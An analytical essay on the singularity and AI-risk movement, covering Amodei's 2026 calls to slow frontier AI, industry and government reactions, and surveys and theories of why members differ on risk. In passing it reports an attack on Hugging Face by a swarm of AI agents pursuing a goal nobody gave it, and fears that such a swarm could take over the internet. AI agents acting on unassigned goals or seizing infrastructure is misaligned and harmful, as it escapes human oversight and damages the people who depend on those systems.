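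By September an Anthropic employee was speaking much like the doomers. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His conclusion was close to Yudkowsky's, and he is the clearest case of someone who made a personal sacrifice to act on it.

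Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but said Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" and was only criticising the industry as a whole (Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*). This is hard to reconcile with Coxon's statement that "neither company" was acting responsibly.

A few days after Coxon left, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI became more powerful without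 better safeguards.

Amodei's first reason is the movement's central belief, and he uses its term, "recursive self-improvement". But he thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt for as long as it takes, because he doubts a short delay would be enough.

They also disagree about the past. Amodei says that people suggested slowing AI "as far back as 2023", when he thought it made little sense. Joy had already called for relinquishment in 2000. Amodei argues that researchers could have done little with the extra time in 2023, because their models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much from today's models about what can go wrong.

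Bostrom's advice to hurry until the system exists and then slow down is closer to Goertzel's 2010 plan than to anything Yudkowsky proposed. Goertzel wanted to build early systems, study them, and only then decide whether to pause. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that if politicians and companies need years to agree on a slowdown, they should have started in 2023, whether or not the models of the time were worth studying.

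Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly supported Amodei. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that it was unclear how far the companies would go, or whether competition law would allow them to slow down together.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's wording gives some support to the suspicion of self-interest, since he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His fears can be sincere and still suit his company, so the best protection is for somebody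 other than Anthropic to set the limits.

The governments that could set those limits were unenthusiastic. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both countries treated the proposal as a matter of national advantage, much as Vinge had predicted.

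### Promises and practice

Amodei had committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November evaluators had started work at Anthropic. This was a real change, but Mowshowitz wrote in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the evaluators still did not have full employee-like access because the companies had trade secrets to protect.

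The companies showed less sign of having slowed down. In *AI #196*, a round-up from late November, Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text during their initial training, and had suggested that companies could use such figures to measure the pace of progress. The round-up also covers OpenAI's release of two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. A company that releases new models might be holding back stronger ones, but outsiders can't tell without the kind of access the evaluators were supposed to have.

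In his second essay, published in November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced AI as a whole. The head of a leading AI company thus wanted legal limits on recursive self-improvement, which the first Singularitarians had wanted to start as soon as possible. Yudkowsky would go much further, because his argument applies to any superintelligence, however people build it.

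Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. An enforceable treaty that included China would largely answer the first point. Campaigners had already planned a March for an AI Treaty for 14 November. The second point is about how much good the world would lose through a delay, and Yudkowsky accepts that a safe superintelligence would be enormously valuable.

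Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree mainly over whether anyone can build a superintelligence safely with methods like today's. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because he thinks developers can reduce the risk by making good choices. Yudkowsky thinks that, of the choices now available to them, only stopping would be enough. Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, since the answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause depends on China. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz objects that he has not explained how the company would find that out in time.

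## Why members differ on the risk: surveys, fieldwork and rival explanations

People close to the singularity movement usually see a higher chance of disaster from AI than other AI researchers do, and they disagree widely among themselves. Surveys can measure these differences but can't show what causes them, though fieldwork among believers gives some clues. Members and critics have also proposed four explanations: that members disagree about facts, that competition and money sway them, that the movement works like a religion, and that its members share an ideology.

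### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The clearest comparison comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey that put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The questions concerned a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and avoided words such as "singularity", which might have associated the survey with one side. Respondents were asked to assume that such a machine would exist one day and to assign probabilities, totalling 100%, to five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

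The group closest to the movement came from two Oxford conferences on AGI, and 72 of its 111 members answered. The survey also went to the 100 most cited living AI researchers, of whom 29 answered. The other two groups were people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, where 43 of 88 answered, and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, where 26 of about 250 answered. The table gives median estimates of how soon superintelligence would follow and mean estimates for outcomes.

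| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Extremely good outcome | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| Philosophy conference | 10% | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Greek association | 5% | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| Most cited researchers | 5% | 50% | 20% | 8% |

The AGI group thought a catastrophe three times as likely as the most cited researchers did, but it also thought an extremely good outcome more likely. It gave the two extremes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% for the most cited researchers. People near the movement therefore expected AI to have larger effects, whether good or bad.

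The two groups most worried about catastrophe also gave the highest probabilities of a fast takeoff. This suggests that beliefs about speed affect how much people worry, though four groups are too few to be sure. Both groups had also attended conferences that the pollsters organised or hosted, and one of the Oxford conferences was about the risks of AGI. People may have gone because they were already worried, or become more worried after hearing the talks.

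The figures for the most cited researchers are sensitive to single answers because only 29 people responded. If one of them had switched from 0% to 100% for catastrophe, the average would have risen by more than three points. Averages also hide disagreement within a group. An average of 24% could mean that everyone said about 24%, or that a quarter of the group said 90% and the rest said 2%.

Disagreement about the risk is older than the movement. Müller and Bostrom quote the AI pioneer Donald Michie's account of a 1972 survey that asked 67 computer scientists about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Transhumanist mailing lists didn't exist then, so the movement can't be the only reason researchers disagree.

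### Surveys of AI researchers and safety researchers

A much larger survey took place in late 2023. Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, presented the answers of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the survey invited authors from six venues, up from two in earlier rounds. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a chance of about 5%, as AlexChalk (2025) notes in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

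One reader of Grace's post objected that only 15% of the people invited had responded, and that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The reader acknowledged that the organisers had taken steps to reduce this problem. The bias could also run the other way, because researchers who think the fears are harmful nonsense have a good reason to answer. The 5% figure is a reasonable guide to what many AI researchers think, but the low response rate makes it imprecise.

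People who work on AI safety give higher figures. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, of whom 44 replied. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports median estimates of 20% for a catastrophe caused by too little technical safety research and 30% for one caused by AI systems that did not do what the people deploying them intended. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, so the results may not include anyone from one of the leading AI companies.

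Small changes in wording or in who answers can greatly change a survey's results. A similar survey asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI. That question covers more possibilities, so the estimates should have been higher, but the median was only 10%.

The most recent figures come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people who attended a private summit in 2026 and agreed to share their answers. They estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

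Some of this variation came from how respondents interpreted the question, so two people could expect much the same future and give very different numbers. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like those of today existed.

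Commenters on the survey argued about how the safety community forms its beliefs. One critic said that organisers invite people partly because they already agree, give them memos by central members of the community, poll them, and then announce that leaders in the field agree. An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it, but replied that attendees had voted on which memos to feature and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them.

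The critic's point is serious, because people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom choose careers in preventing the danger. Another commenter added that the summit probably also selected for people who expect AGI soon. Half of the respondents gave a median date for AGI between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, which used a stricter definition, the middle half of the answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

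The difference between 5% and 25% is hard to interpret. Safety researchers may know more about the risk than other AI researchers, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. A survey that followed the same people from before they joined the field could help separate these explanations.

### Surveys of transhumanists and LessWrong readers

Many transhumanists do not share the movement's belief. In a survey by the transhumanist think tank IEET, a third of transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to "singularitarianism", a term used loosely here so that belief alone counts. The share was 40% among technoprogressives, who want governments to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* blames this on the idea's appeal to libertarians who dismiss inequality and global warming because they expect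 the Singularity to solve every problem. IEET was promoting technoprogressivism at the time, so it had reason to favor this explanation.

Other surveys asked what members expected to happen. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that almost a third of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association survey predicted "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He was surprised that so many people seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results. But "cataclysmic" can simply mean huge and sudden, and some respondents may have been looking forward to the change. The question didn't separate how big the change would be from whether it would be good, so the answers can't show how many respondents feared it.

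Terasem, another transhumanist organisation, asked people what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years. In the results IEET published, 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by the Singularity, 25.8% chose slow human progress, and 14.3% chose expansion into space. All other answers made up only 3.4%, so very few people can have chosen a disaster. The survey was light-hearted, and some people gave their place of residence as "Narnia", but it suggests that optimism was common among the transhumanists who answered it.

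LessWrong has asked its readers about the risk more directly. For years its surveys included a question on how likely it was that people would not reach 2100 without a disaster that killed over nine-tenths of them. A respondent who misread the double negative might answer 10% instead of 90%. The question also covers every kind of catastrophe, so a high answer might reflect a fear of nuclear war or engineered viruses. In one round with about 550 respondents, nearly two-thirds had never taken the survey before, so a change between rounds could come from new respondents rather than from earlier ones changing their minds.

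Anyone who visits these sites can choose whether to answer, so nobody can calculate a proper response rate. Keen members are more likely to take part than people who drifted away, perhaps because they stopped believing. Such surveys can show that some members hold a view and how it relates to their other views, but not what share of the whole movement holds it, especially since the movement has no list of members to sample from.

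### Fieldwork among believers

Researchers who spend time with believers can learn things a questionnaire would miss. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci uses "Apocalyptic AI" to mean the belief that machines will soon become transcendently intelligent and that people will join them by uploading their minds. For *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many older staff knew Moravec and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction.

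Geraci also surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30% had read at least one book of this kind. This shows how far the ideas had spread, but a hobbyist can read Kurzweil and disagree with him. Geraci's visit to Carnegie Mellon suggests that engineers can know about the belief and find it irrelevant to building robots.

The anthropologist Beth Singler compared hopeful and fearful believers and argued that anxiety lies behind both attitudes, according to Geraci and Robinson's summary in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019). Her hopeful example was a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain with about 60 people. One speaker urged the audience to use technology to end suffering and not to stop at writing journal articles. During a session for newcomers, Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded rather like religious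 talk about God, and the organisers strongly denied it.

Her example of fear was LessWrong's reaction to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it and wrote that the original post had caused psychological damage to some readers. In both examples, people felt pressure to act because of the future they expected.

Singler's account helps explain why hopeful and fearful members can sound so similar, but it doesn't explain why an anxious person joins one group rather than the other. The Basilisk is also an extreme example. A reader can become very worried about AI by reading an argument about how developers train it, without thinking about punishment by a future machine.

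### Disagreement about facts

The simplest explanation is that members have different beliefs about AI and draw sensible conclusions from them. If this is right, those who expect AGI sooner or a faster takeoff should be more worried, and members should change their minds when they encounter better evidence or arguments.

The surveys give this some support. Among the four groups surveyed in 2012 and 2013, those that gave a fast takeoff the highest chance also gave catastrophe the highest chance. In the 2026 survey of safety leaders, people who expected AGI sooner tended to estimate a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), so the dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The true link may be stronger, because most of the group gave similar dates, which makes any effect harder to detect.

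Some differences in attitude come from values rather than factual beliefs. Sutton and Yudkowsky both think machines could take over from people, but Sutton welcomes the prospect and Yudkowsky wants to prevent it. They disagree about what is worth preserving, so measuring takeoff speed would not settle their disagreement.

Another difficulty is that the most important facts are unknown, so something other than evidence may influence what people believe. A researcher might expect a slow takeoff because the evidence persuades her, or because a fast one would mean she ought to give up her job. She would probably give the same reasons in either case.

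### Competition and money

If competition and money explain the difference, people who profit from AI should be less worried than equally knowledgeable people who don't, and some should become more worried after they leave. None of these surveys compares people in this way. The AGI group of 2012 fits this explanation poorly, because it gave the highest estimate of the chance of catastrophe even though many of its members were trying to build AGI. But the group also gave a high chance of an extremely good outcome, a prediction that would help anyone looking for funding.

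The self-interest explanation, in its usual form, is also too flexible to test, because it counts both warnings and reassurance as support. Critics accuse company heads of ignoring the danger to protect their profits, and also of exaggerating it to impress investors or burden smaller rivals with regulation. Either accusation may still be true of a particular person.

A better version of the argument uses competition to explain what people do rather than what they believe. Suppose a company head thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone if her rivals build it first, and an 18% chance if her own more careful company does. If she expects her rivals to continue whatever she does, she has a reason to keep building, although she would much prefer everyone to stop. She fully accepts the warning, and competition affects only how she responds to it.

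One of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 reasoned similarly, writing that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence". If this version is right, people in such a race would support limits that bind everyone, even while refusing to stop alone.

### The "rapture of the nerds"

Critics have long joked that the Singularity is the "rapture of the nerds", which Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 novel. The joke refers to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly take believers up to heaven before a time of suffering on Earth. Geraci quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who thought books on the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

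Scholars of religion have made the comparison more carefully. Geraci and Robinson identify four features that Apocalyptic AI shares with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses:

- **A divided world.** Believers separate mind from body and value the mind more.
- **Alienation.** They feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly and then die.
- **A perfect new world.** Intelligent machines will spread through the universe.
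- **New bodies.** People will enter this world by uploading their minds into machines.

The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil fairly well. Geraci points out that Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written about the need for a new religion. The comparison fits much less well for someone who expects AI to kill everyone and has no interest in uploading.

Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, divides "technological millenarianism" into two forms. The optimistic form expects people to create a golden age through their own efforts, and the pessimistic form expects technology to destroy humanity or erase what makes it distinctive. The classification is useful, but it also shows the main weakness of the religious explanation. If both hopeful and fearful members fit the pattern, it can't explain why a particular member is one or the other.

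Some writers go further and use the resemblance to apocalyptic stories to judge whether the warnings are true. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sets out six stages that most such stories share: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, the threat is a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and the rescuers are the researchers who solve alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

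That conclusion doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. In Thelot's secular version of the story, scientists divert an asteroid at the last moment. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, their warning would fit several of the stages and still be correct. People would have to check the asteroid's orbit, just as they have to check the arguments about AI.

Thelot also cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know when the world will end. It is weaker evidence that the world is safe, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

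Members of the movement reply that their belief lacks the features that matter most in a religion. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 ruled out mystical routes to the Singularity, special rewards for believers and authority over other members. Data on past forecasts support the movement on one point, since people did not systematically predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death.

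A movement can have religious features even if its members deny them. Geraci borrows a definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. By that definition the movement probably is religious, but so is almost any serious discussion of superintelligence, including one that concludes superintelligence is impossible. The label is therefore little help in predicting how members will respond to evidence.

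Geraci's comparison with Japan is more informative because it suggests a prediction. In Shinto, spiritual power can exist in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some Japanese factories introduced robots. Geraci argues that this helps explain why Japan has welcomed robots into public life. If he is right, people raised in different religious traditions should have different hopes and fears about AI, even when they agree about the technology.

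Researchers could also test this within the movement. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 30% of respondents came from families without religious beliefs, and their estimates could be compared with those of readers from religious families. Any such study should consider more than religion. Syed Mustafa Ali, in an article included by Geraci and Robinson, criticises Geraci for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

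### The TESCREAL thesis

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the movement is part of a larger bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, as Brennan explains in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. "Singularitarian" is again used loosely to mean anyone who expects people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

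Torres, a former longtermist, thinks the bundle of ideologies is dangerous because it promises something close to heaven. If trillions of happy people might live in the future, almost any harm to people alive today could seem worth it. On this account, members discount warnings because they are willing to put people at risk now for the sake of that future.

Brennan accepts that the concept helps outsiders notice assumptions that insiders take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think human minds are not unique, AI will largely determine the future, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

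If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share the ideology but want opposite policies, the ideology can't explain why they differ on risk. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. Many people also accept only part of the ideology. An effective altruist, for example, might fear advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

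Torres, for example, rejects the bundle but supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so wants much the same policy on AI as Yudkowsky. Bostrom's calculations are also evidence against the idea that concern for the distant future makes people reckless about extinction. In 2003, he counted future people and put safety far ahead of speed. His later argument for accepting much greater risks counted only people already alive.

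Brennan is less convincing on Torres's motives. Brennan attributes Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress", after admitting that Torres may not hold these views as strongly as stated. Someone who loves technology could still object to a small group with similar assumptions having so much influence over AI. The thesis is more useful for explaining how members came to share institutions and donors, much as Fisher and Severini trace the spread of the movement's assumptions. It also helps explain why members take superintelligence seriously at all, whether they fear it or want it.

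### Good's unnoticed change of mind

Good's late fear of extinction went unheeded mainly because hardly anyone knew about it until 2013, so none of the four explanations is needed here.

The explanations are more useful for Good's own change of mind. He said that international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The first explanation fits him best because this was a factual belief about how countries would behave, although it concerned competition. He had no AI company to protect, and unlike most apocalyptic prophets, he did not promise a paradise after the disaster in the few sentences that survive.

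### Yudkowsky's public reversal

Yudkowsky's reversal also fits the explanation that members differ on the risk because they hold different factual beliefs. He gave up his plan to build a superintelligence after he lost confidence that it would be ethical. He changed his mind slowly, and not by reason alone, but his conclusions followed his beliefs about how such a machine would behave.

Money is a poor explanation of the reversal, because he had an institute and a donor ready to support the original project. After changing his mind he could still raise money for safety research, but he had to give up the project he cared about most.

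Religion and ideology explain why Yudkowsky continued to believe that superintelligence would decide humanity's future and that a good outcome would be immensely valuable. The apocalyptic pattern doesn't explain why he went from expecting salvation to expecting doom, because both expectations fit it.

The people who rejected his warning are harder to explain. Goertzel disputed its premises one by one, but he was also building the kind of system it warned against, so either factual disagreement or self-interest could explain his response. Legg is a clearer case. He objected in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, when he did not yet have that company to protect, so his disagreement about the best strategy was probably sincere.

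### Company leaders who warn and build

Competition best fits the behaviour of the company leaders, who seem to take the risk seriously but don't want a rival to get ahead. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, yet their companies continue to develop more capable models. They would have had little reason to ask for a slowdown if they had dismissed the danger, but they would probably have slowed down further by themselves if they had acted on their fears alone.

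Beliefs about facts also matter. Amodei thinks developers can greatly reduce the danger by using extra time well, while Yudkowsky thinks current methods will almost certainly fail. The leaders' calls came after the attack on Hugging Face and faster progress in automated AI research, which suggests that events influenced them. A long-held ideology or religious outlook would not explain why they spoke up in 2026.

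Amodei has asked for legal limits on the whole industry, as one would expect if he kept developing AI because of competition. But he also objects to a pause for reasons other than fear of rivals, so competition is probably only part of why he continues.
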